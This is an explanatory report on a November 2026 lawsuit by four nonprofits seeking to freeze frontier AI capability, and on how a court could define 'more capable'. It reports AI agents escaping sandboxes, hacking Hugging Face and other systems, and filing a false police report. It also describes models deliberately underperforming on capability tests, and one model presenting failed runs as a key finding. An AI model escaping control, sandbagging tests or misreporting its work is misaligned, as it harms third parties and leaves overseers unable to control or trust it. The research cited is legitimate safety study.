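# The injunction sought in November 2026 against AI models more capable than today's frontier

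## The lawsuit and the order it asks for

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's artificial intelligence companies in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an injunction, a court order enforced by penalties, that would forbid the companies to develop or deploy AI systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing. It would also forbid research in which AI systems work toward more capable successors without a human deciding the steps. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentary on the 63-page complaint, Hetzscholdt (2026) ranks the proposal among the most consequential interventions in a technology that anyone has sought from a court.

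When the plaintiffs sued, Congress had stopped short of regulating AI and President Trump had encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a White House accord on outside safety checks in September, but *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes) notes that it sets no mandatory timeline and carries no penalties.

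### The parties and the claim

The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; The Alliance for Secure AI, whose legal name is Future Tech Insights Inc.; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They say the threat from the companies' models has forced them to divert resources from other planned work, which bears on whether they have the right to sue. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, who was attorney general of New Jersey until January 2026 and then founded a law firm in Newark, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

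The plaintiffs sued seven legal entities: Anthropic PBC, Google LLC, Meta Platforms, Inc., OpenAI Group PBC (the business), the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that controls it), SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. Most reports speak of five companies; OpenAI and SpaceX each account for two of the entities.

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* rests entirely on one California statute, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which begins at section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code and covers unlawful and unfair business practices. The plaintiffs list five practices they call unlawful. They also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with health, safety or property that affects a whole community. They want the companies to stop this conduct and do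 not seek damages.

### Three kinds of injunction

California courts can grant an injunction at three stages of a case. A temporary restraining order is for emergencies. A judge can issue it within days, sometimes before the other side can respond, and it normally lasts only a few weeks, until a fuller hearing. A preliminary injunction follows a hearing at which both sides submit written evidence, and it lasts until the case is decided. Because the judge has not yet found that anyone broke the law, the plaintiffs must usually post a bond to cover the defendants' losses if the order proves mistaken. A permanent injunction is part of the final judgment, after the plaintiffs have proved their case, which could take years in a dispute of this size.

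A complaint starts a case and sets out what the plaintiffs want at the end of it. To ask a judge for an earlier order, they have to file a separate application with evidence.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. It is built on a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers measure the scale of training by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used, counted in FLOP.

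The result can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers then turn to post-training. They show the model examples of good answers and have it repeatedly attempt tasks such as programming problems, while an algorithm reinforces whatever led to success. Much of a current model's skill at long reasoning and at using software comes from this stage.

A developer can also make a finished model more capable without changing its parameters, by letting it reason longer before answering, connecting it to a web browser or a computer where it can run code, or having many copies work on one problem. Capability can therefore rise at every stage, including after training ends, and an "AI system" (the term used in accounts of the requested order) may include more than the model itself.

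A model acquires its abilities in training, unlike conventional software, which follows rules written by a programmer. Its developers therefore cannot fully explain how it reaches a given decision or predict everything it will do. The plaintiffs rely heavily on this point in the Platkin LLP complaint, where they call frontier systems "black boxes" and argue that companies cannot protect the public from something they do not understand. Hetzscholdt accepts that developers' understanding is incomplete but disputes the plaintiffs' conclusion. He points out that nobody can predict aircraft, drugs or financial markets with certainty either, and that society permits them because people can assess, limit and monitor the risks. In his view, the plaintiffs must also show that the available controls are inadequate for the danger.

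### AI agents and the Hugging Face incident

The plaintiffs' evidence on control comes mostly from AI agents, which are systems that go beyond answering questions and carry out a task in many steps, choosing and taking actions as they go. The Platkin LLP complaint defines them partly in OpenAI's words, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf."

The plaintiffs' leading example dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability. The models worked as agents inside environments that were supposed to be sealed off. According to Hetzscholdt, the agents communicated with one another despite restrictions meant to prevent it, exploited vulnerabilities to reach the internet, and broke into production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs say that hundreds of agents were involved and that OpenAI did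 not notice until days later.

The evidence for this incident is unusually solid for a complaint, since OpenAI has acknowledged it and Hugging Face has published its own findings. The plaintiffs also list four smaller incidents: an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the bypassing of a paywall around vote-count data in Georgia. According to the press reports they cite, two of these involved OpenAI's models and two involved Anthropic's. None of the five incidents that open the complaint involves Google, Meta or SpaceX, although the requested order would restrain all five companies equally.

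The July attack also helps explain why the plaintiffs ask for such a broad order. It arose during a company's own testing, when no customer was using the agents, so a ban on releasing dangerous models would not have prevented it.

### The two clauses

A complaint ends with a prayer for relief, which lists what the plaintiffs want the judge to order. Published accounts of this complaint paraphrase the prayer rather than quote it, and some are more precise than others. The two most precise, from EconoTimes and Hetzscholdt, are so similar that both probably follow the complaint's wording.

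The request has two parts, one of which is a freeze on more capable systems. According to EconoTimes, the defendants could not develop or deploy AI systems "more capable than their most capable systems at the time of filing." Hetzscholdt has "most advanced" for "most capable" and gives the date, 12 November 2026, but otherwise agrees. A court would have to compare all later systems with that baseline. Because the order covers development as well as deployment, a company would violate it by building a more capable system, even if the system stayed in the laboratory. The word "their" could mean that each company has its own ceiling, in which case a company behind the leader could never catch up, or that all of them share the highest one.

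The other part is a ban on autonomous AI research. EconoTimes describes it once as a bar on the companies "using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research and development" of more capable systems, and once as a request to prevent the AI systems from doing so. Only the version addressed to the companies can work as law, because an AI system is not a party to the case and a judge cannot punish it.

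The ban on using AI to research more capable systems overlaps with the general freeze on developing them, but it applies earlier, because research by AI toward such a system would violate it even if nobody ever built the system. A judge who found the general freeze too broad or too vague could also grant this ban alone, to address what worries the plaintiffs most, a runaway process in which AI improves itself until humans can no longer control it.

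Other reports describe a broader order. The Associated Press wrote that the plaintiffs want to stop the companies from developing or deploying "new AI models." Reuters, in a story republished as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), described an order against further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Most headlines use "freeze" or "stop", including the plaintiffs' own, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Under the more exact wording, a company could still release a new model that was no more capable than the baseline, such as a cheaper one or one that made fewer mistakes about medicine without being stronger overall, though that line may be hard to draw. The Associated Press's wording would rule out any new model. The narrower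 reading is better supported, because the two accounts that set out the comparison with the filing date agree on it and the looser phrases look like journalists' shorthand.

The companies could therefore keep using everything they had on 12 November, presumably including the models behind the July attack. This is odd for a complaint that opens with the harm those models have already done. The plaintiffs' answer, in the third paragraph of the Platkin LLP complaint, is that today's frontier systems "are the least capable they will ever be." On that reasoning, the incidents are a warning about what comes next, and the requested order would cap future danger without reducing the present level.

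### Whether the freeze would end

The requested order most likely has no end date and no list of safeguards that would lift it. The summary of Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* (2026) describes a freeze "until safety guardrails and public accountability are in place," but no such condition appears in the two close paraphrases of the request or in the Associated Press and Reuters reports. A condition that decides when five of the world's largest AI developers may resume work would be hard to overlook in a summary of the request, so Common Dreams was most likely describing the campaign's political aim.

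Plaintiffs elsewhere have drafted such requests differently, specifying at least roughly what OpenAI would have to do to continue development. Florida has asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, as Claims Journal reports.

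An order without an end date need not last forever. "Permanent" means only that the injunction is part of the final judgment. California law lets a court modify or dissolve a final injunction when the facts behind it have materially changed, when the law has changed, or when the ends of justice call for it. A company that had found a reliable way to control its systems could ask the judge to lift or change the order on that basis. Because the requested order sets no condition for lifting it, the company would have to propose a safety standard as well as prove that it had met it, and the judge would have to decide whether that standard was good enough without guidance from the order.

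### Where the case stands

As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Meta declined to comment to Reuters, and the other companies did not immediately reply. The copy of the complaint on the Platkin firm's website has a blank case number, which is common in copies that lawyers publish on the day they file.

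By early December 2026, no news report appears to have given a case number, named a judge, or mentioned a response or a ruling. The defendants' silence is unremarkable because California gives a defendant 30 days to respond after formal delivery of the complaint, so even a company that received it on the first day would not have to answer before mid-December.

The plaintiffs have most probably not applied for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction, since no report mentions one. Trial court filings often go unreported, but a motion to halt frontier AI development within weeks would have been news, and the plaintiffs, who gave the Associated Press the first report of their complaint, would have had good reason to publicise it. They can still file one at any time before judgment. Florida sued OpenAI in June but did not request an early order until September, and Claims Journal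 described that motion as still pending in mid-November.

Until a judge grants such a motion, the lawsuit does not stop the companies from training and releasing stronger models, but the baseline stays fixed at 12 November 2026. If the plaintiffs won only at the end of a trial, perhaps years later, the order they have requested would block the next model and also require the companies to stop deploying every system that had passed the baseline in the meantime, including ones their customers had come to depend on.

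## What "more capable" could mean

A freeze on more capable systems can work only if a company can tell which systems it covers. California courts do not punish people for disobeying an order that did not make clear what it required, and they interpret ambiguous wording in favour of the accused. But the wording only has to be reasonably precise.

The leading case is *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1997. The city of San Jose had sued gang members as a public nuisance in a four-block neighbourhood. A judge had forbidden them to appear in public there with any "known" member of the gang, or to confront, annoy, harass or provoke residents and visitors. An appeals court struck out both provisions. The Supreme Court restored them, reasoning that loose words can be clear enough when read in light of the order's purpose. It also interpreted "known" to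 require the city to prove that a defendant knew the other person was a gang member.

Both steps would help the four nonprofits. A judge could read "more capable" in light of the dangers described in the complaint, and could hold a company responsible only for systems it knew exceeded the limit. The companies use this vocabulary themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out five days after the filing, as the company's "new frontier model", and a company that sells a model as its strongest can hardly claim it didn't know. But the companies would presumably tone down their advertising. People who measure AI for a living also disagree about which of two models is more capable, whereas everyone knows roughly what it means to annoy somebody.

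Federal courts follow a stricter rule, Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires a judge to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail without referring to the complaint or any other document. A federal order therefore could not simply forbid any model that ranks higher on a particular website. The rule does not bind a state court in San Francisco.

Because the order would cover development, a company would need to know before or during training whether the finished model will be too capable, but it cannot test that model until it exists. If the definition of "more capable" relied on test results, a company could breach the order before it had any way of knowing. Training compute is the one common measure that a company can set in advance, but it is a poor predictor of capability.

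### A capability index

The order could measure capability with a single score that combines many tests. The best documented one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and its code is public. Epoch AI owns the index, but Google DeepMind, one of the defendants, funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its researchers worked on the paper.

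The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Every model has a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, both on one scale, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them to the score the model should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how fast the score climbs as C rises above D. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above both. Multiplying this gap by the slopes gives 0.37 and 0.97, which the formula turns into expected scores of 59% and 72%.

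Epoch AI works backwards from models' actual scores to estimate which capabilities, difficulties and slopes are plausible given all the scores together. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI fixes the values of two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For any other model, the method produces a range of plausible values. Epoch AI publishes the average as the model's score, with an interval around it that has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

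On 9 November, three days before the nonprofits sued, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain went with roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete.

Smaller gaps are harder to judge. For example, if the baseline model scored 169 and a new one 171, each with an interval of three points either way, the intervals would overlap (166 to 172 and 168 to 174). If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each score would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and the difference between the scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.6. There would then be a 78% chance that the new model really is stronger. The gap would have to be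 a little over four points for that chance to reach 95%.

Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. An order that used the index would have to set the probability at which a company is in breach. If that threshold were 72%, more than a quarter of the models exactly at it would be no more capable than the baseline.

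A model's score can also change without any change to the model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October Fable 5.1 was at 166, and by 11 November GPT-6 Astra was at 169. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results, so old scores change, and a new statistical method in November moved the scores of stronger models by about a point on average. Scores on other indices have changed much more. According to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 led 66 to 61 on a widely cited index until a new version of the index tied the two models at 53.

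A judge could stop the drift by fixing one version of the index, with its list of tests, on the filing date. But models eventually approach the maximum score on a fixed set of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. No later model can do visibly better on those. The index's formula also never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch AI counts a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% implies a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would imply only 22. The other benchmarks moderate the estimate, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that the index remains sensitive to the value chosen for a perfect score.

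Testers can avoid this problem by running the new model and the baseline model side by side on the same current tests, instead of comparing new scores with old ones. Any drift then affects both models alike. Each company would have to keep its November 2026 systems in working order, and someone would have to choose the tests carefully. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, of eight benchmarks Epoch AI reviewed in October, it verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

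An overall score also doesn't show how models differ by subject. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. If the order forbade any model that beat the baseline in any subject, it would forbid nearly every new model. If only the overall score counted, a company could comply while making a model much better at AI research, as long as the model got worse in other subjects.

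Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in how well they do useful work. Epoch AI's staff gave models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results as they would an employee's. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index with about the same score, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on these tasks in the November round. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a summary of the October round, gives some of the reasons. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train for them, and models do worse at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then presented those failures as a key finding. A judge worried about AI doing unsupervised research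 would want to know how often a model makes such mistakes, which the index does not measure.

### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures how long a job can be before the model is as likely to fail as to succeed, which is easier to explain in a courtroom. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take from seconds to many hours. They run the model on the same tasks and fit an S-shaped curve like Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the human working time in place of the difficulty. The model's time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%.

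These estimates are rough for the most capable models. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If an order had used that model as its baseline, nobody could have told from these estimates whether a successor with a ten-hour horizon was more capable. Measuring stronger models requires longer tasks, which are scarce because a specialist has to spend days on each.

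The choice of success rate can also reverse a ranking. At 50%, Opus 4.5 was far ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. At 80%, OpenAI's model led with a horizon of 32 minutes to Opus 4.5's 27. Which rate matters depends on the danger. Someone who cannot check a model's work needs it to be reliable, but a hacker can let an agent retry until something works, so a 50% success rate is enough.

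The focus on software is a weakness in a general measure but useful here, because the plaintiffs most fear AI that improves AI, which is mostly software work. Task length would be a good part of a definition, with a wide margin for error.

### Training compute

Legislators have mostly avoided these problems by counting the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. This is an excellent standard of conduct because a company has to reserve the chips before training starts, so it knows the figure in advance.

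However, those thresholds determine which developers have extra duties and were not chosen as ceilings. By outside estimates, the largest training runs passed 10^26 in 2025, so a ceiling at that level would forbid models weaker than ones already on sale. The order would instead have to limit each company to the size of its largest run before the filing, a figure companies rarely publish.

Even an exact limit on compute would let models become more capable as algorithms improved. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a company that kept its compute constant would after two years get results that had once taken eight times as much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated the rate again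 from benchmark scores, and its results agreed with the earlier work.

SB 53 counts the compute used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run. Under a ceiling, the same rule would stop a company from fine-tuning its strongest model at all, even to make it safer, because any extra compute would put the model over the limit. But leaving post-training out of the count would exempt the stage that gives current models much of their skill.

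Compute is still useful as a trigger for testing. The injunction could require a company to pause and test whenever a training run passes set amounts of compute, which would warn the company before the model exceeded the capability limit.

### Dangerous capabilities only

A judge who found a general ceiling too broad could limit the order to the abilities that make these systems dangerous, such as breaking into computers, helping to make biological weapons, escaping a developer's control and improving AI without human direction. Companies could then keep building better translators and tutors, and the order would stay close to the complaint. According to Bot Mutiny, the practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful include deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

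Dangerous abilities do not develop separately from useful ones. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which a model called GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked back to the flaws they repaired. A programmer who maintains a browser needs much the same skill. So even if a developer kept all material about cyberattacks out of training, its next model might hack better than the last because it was a better programmer. A ceiling on hacking alone would hold back a good deal of ordinary progress in software.

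Ceilings on tests matter even more here than for a general index, because a short list may contain only one or two tests for each danger. GPT-6 Astra already scores 100% on ExploitBench. If that were the test for hacking, OpenAI could never break the order on hacking, because no later model could score higher. Epoch AI publishes a separate cyber index that includes many hacking benchmarks not in its general index, and models would take longer to reach the ceiling on a broad set like that.

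The plaintiffs' strongest objection would be that a list covers only known dangers. Their complaint calls the companies' systems black boxes, and anyone who accepts that has little reason to trust a list drawn up in advance.

### Scores that understate a system

Companies normally want high scores, so the usual worry is that they will inflate them. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Under the requested order, a company would instead want its new model to look no better than its old one, and it could often arrange that without lying.

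Refusals are the easiest way for a model to score below its actual ability. GDPx, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tests expert work in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lose points because safety filters sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. They rank the models both with and without those fields and consider either ranking defensible. Anthropic keeps a version of Fable 5.2 without the safeguards, called Mythos 5.2, for vetted groups, according to Linford (2026) in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*. A tester could mistake the two for different models because only Fable 5.2 has the filters. If an order covers development, models have to be measured without their filters, since the developer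 can remove them at any time.

Tools and running time can change a model's score without any training. The ECI uses each model's best result across settings such as reasoning modes, according to the trade site Aigazine. A model that does better with longer reasoning can therefore score higher with the same parameters. If the word "systems" in the request includes the software around a model, a better connection to a web browser might put an old model in breach. A company could keep making its models more capable through tools alone if the order covered only models.

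The order would also have to fix the budget at which testers compare two systems, because a lower price can make a model more capable in practice. According to OpenAI's figures in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A customer with a fixed budget could use GPT-6.2 Astra to attempt each job more than three times instead of once.

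The hardest problem is a model that deliberately underperforms on tests without being told to. Many models can recognise a test, and some mention it in their written reasoning. Researchers have also seen models fail tests on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and files showing that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic ability. The model scored 34%, compared with 99% when the files gave it a reason to do well.

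The requested order would put every new model in much the same position, because a score above the baseline would stop the company from using the model, and news of the order would be in the model's training data. Testers have a partial remedy in further training. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that brief training on a few good solutions often restored it. It is less certain that this would work on a much stronger model that hides an ability of its own accord.

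### Whose systems set the baseline

On Epoch AI's index, a separate ceiling for each company would differ much from a single shared one. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart. With separate ceilings, Google would have to stay about eight points behind Anthropic. If the old relation between the index and task length still holds, Google's models would be limited to tasks about a third as long as those Anthropic's could do.

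A shared ceiling looks fairer and would still stop the frontier from moving, but each company would need to know how capable its rivals' systems were on 12 November, including any they kept secret. With a separate ceiling, a company only has to compare its new model with its own old one. The rule that orders be definite therefore favours separate ceilings, even though they are harsher on companies that are behind. A judge could soften this by letting each company match the best model that any defendant had released to the public, since everyone can test that one.

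Unreleased models are a bigger gap in the request. It does not mention release, so the natural reading includes whatever models the companies had in the laboratory on the filing date. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported on 7 November that a research system had proved an 18-year-old conjecture in quantum computing with an unreleased Anthropic model. If that model was stronger than Fable 5.2, counting it towards the baseline would let Anthropic release a more capable model during the freeze. If only released models count, Anthropic already had a system that the order would have forbidden it to develop.

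"More capable" is even harder to apply to partly trained models. According to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida asked a court to restrict it, and would not resume until more safeguards were in place. Such a model might be judged by the capability it had reached on 12 November, and finishing its training would then break the order.

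The clearest rule is to count models that the company had finished training by that date, whether or not it had released them. Developers save copies of a model's parameters during training, and a dated copy is good evidence of what existed at the time. The drawback is that the public would not know the capability limit.

### One release under each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. This would have been the first hard case if a judge had granted the requested order on the day of the filing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) also gives OpenAI's comparison with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The comparison leaves out nine tasks that Fable 5.2 had passed to a fallback model.

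| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra against GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra against Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | about 5 points higher | about level |
| Agents' Last Exam (OpenAI's figures) | 5.2 points higher | 5.5 points higher |
| GDPx | higher: 19.3% against 12% at most | higher: 19.3% against 16.4% |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | level, at 65% | 17 points lower |

If each company had its own ceiling, OpenAI would be in breach on the index and on both sets of professional tasks. It would not be in breach on Epoch AI's hand-graded work tasks, if the October and November rounds are comparable. If all companies shared a ceiling at the level of Fable 5.2, OpenAI would also comply on the index, but not on GDPx or Agents' Last Exam. If the old relation between index scores and task length still holds, the five-point gain on the index corresponds to about twice the task length,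 so OpenAI would probably breach its own ceiling on a measure like METR's.

Under a limit on training compute, the model would probably have been allowed if post-training were excluded from the count. OpenAI produced it within weeks of its predecessor and sells it for less, which suggests further training of an existing model more than a much larger run from scratch. If that guess is right, the model would probably have breached a limit that included post-training.

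If unreleased models count, GPT-6.2 Astra may itself be the baseline, because OpenAI had almost certainly finished most of it, though not necessarily all, by 12 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops and of tasks the model abandoned too soon. OpenAI replied that some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements. The legality of the release could then depend on what a few days of final adjustments had added.

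The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day for everyday work, is no safer from the injunction. According to OpenAI's figures in Newsroom America, it scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test called LifeVal at about a seventh of the cost. Fable 5.2 belongs to the baseline on every reading, since Anthropic released it on 9 November.

### A wording that a company could follow

The best definition combines parts of the others. It compares two models directly, so it doesn't depend on an index that changes. It lists its tests in the order itself, as Rule 65(d) would require. The tests concentrate on a few dangerous fields and on hard, long tasks, where improvements appear first. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that the difference appears on difficult work. Hard tests in each field also suit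 models with uneven abilities. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) finds that Fable 5.2 is often at the level of a human expert in some parts of a job and well behind in others.

The margin for error needs care because, with a 95% threshold in each of four fields, a new model exactly as good as the old one would have about a 19% chance of failing in at least one by bad luck. Requiring two failures in the same field, with fresh tasks the second time, reduces that chance to about 1%. The margin does let a company make its models slightly more capable, by perhaps four points on Epoch AI's scale, but only once, because the baseline is fixed.

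Two gaps remain. Better tools would help the old and the new model alike, so progress through tools would go unchecked, and a model that hides its abilities from every tester would pass. The wording is also narrower than what the plaintiffs want, since it leaves all other fields free. It would, however, tell a company what to do on a given day:

> Each defendant shall keep a working copy of the most capable AI model it had finished training by 12 November 2026. It shall not deploy or continue to train any other model that it knows, or that the tests listed in this order show, to be more capable than the saved model in software engineering, AI research, hacking or biology. The tests show this if, in each of two rounds with different tasks, there is at least a 95% probability that the new model is better in the same field. Both models shall have the same tools, time and computing budget in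 each round, and no safety filters. The defendant shall run the tests before it deploys a new model and, during training, each time it has used another tenth of the compute used to train the saved model. If the saved model scores above 80% on a listed test, either side may ask the court to replace that test with a harder one.

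## Which work the order would forbid

The requested freeze uses two verbs, "develop" and "deploy", to cover the months of work behind a frontier model, and the published accounts of the request define neither. A California judge would probably look first at SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier developers. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the third party receives it mainly to help develop or evaluate it. The law doesn't define "develop", but a company counts as a frontier developer once it has started training a frontier model, based on both the compute it has used so far and the compute it intends to use.

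### From the first idea to a finished model

The freeze probably does not cover research on algorithms. EconoTimes paraphrases the first clause as covering "developing or deploying" systems and the second as covering "research and development", and lawyers generally presume that different words in one document have different meanings. If the complaint keeps that difference, human researchers could continue looking for better algorithms during the freeze, and a company released from the order could use everything they had found in its next model.

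Before a large training run, developers train a series of much smaller models to compare designs and settings. Read literally, the order would not cover these models, because none comes near the baseline. But if a company's own plans tie its trial runs to a forbidden model, a judge could fairly count them as part of that model's development, just as testing a scale-model wing in a wind tunnel is part of developing an aircraft.

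"Develop" is hardest to apply to the full training run. A judge could hold that the breach occurs when the model's ability passes the baseline. This reading fits the words best, but nobody can observe that moment, and a model may pass the baseline only when post-training brings out what it can do. A judge could instead look at the company's purpose, which would often be easy to prove because companies rarely spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run without writing down what they hope to get. But a company would then be in breach even if its run failed, and would not be in breach if it set out to make a cheap model that passed the baseline by accident.

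Stopping a run partway is at least practical, because OpenAI halted development twice within three months in 2026. The first halt followed the Hugging Face attack in July. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the second came in late September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026) places this pause in the week before Florida's motion, so OpenAI was not reacting to the motion, although later reports might suggest it was.

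Reuters was still reporting the pause on 12 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra five days later. The company may have trained the model before the pause, or it may not have counted the finishing work as training one of its "most capable models". An order that forbade only "training" would leave similar doubt about which work it covered.

Any sensible reading of "develop" includes post-training, because it can turn a permitted model into a forbidden one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, reports that the company added reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving for the 2025 model, along with a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. Building better tools around an existing model would also count if "system" covers those tools.

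### Internal use and release

Whether a company's own use of a model counts as deployment matters mainly for models finished between the filing and the judgment. A final injunction would come too late to forbid building them, so it could reach them only through the word "deploy". Under SB 53's definition, a company that uses a model only in its own work has not deployed it. The company could therefore take the model off the market and keep using it for AI research indefinitely, which is close to what the plaintiffs fear most. The order should define deployment to include internal use, with an exception for safety tests.

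A model can also be developed but never released. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before releasing it, as Wheatley (2026) reported alongside Florida's motion in *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*. OpenAI had still developed that model in every ordinary sense. If OpenAI kept the parameters and unreleased models count, the scrapped model could even be part of the baseline.

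Releasing a model to even a few selected partners is deployment if they use it for real work. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted cyber defenders, without its usual guardrails on hacking, and planned to offer it to developers, businesses and consumers later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). But SB 53 exempts access given to an outside laboratory only to test a model, and a judge should exempt it too, since the order can't work without testers.

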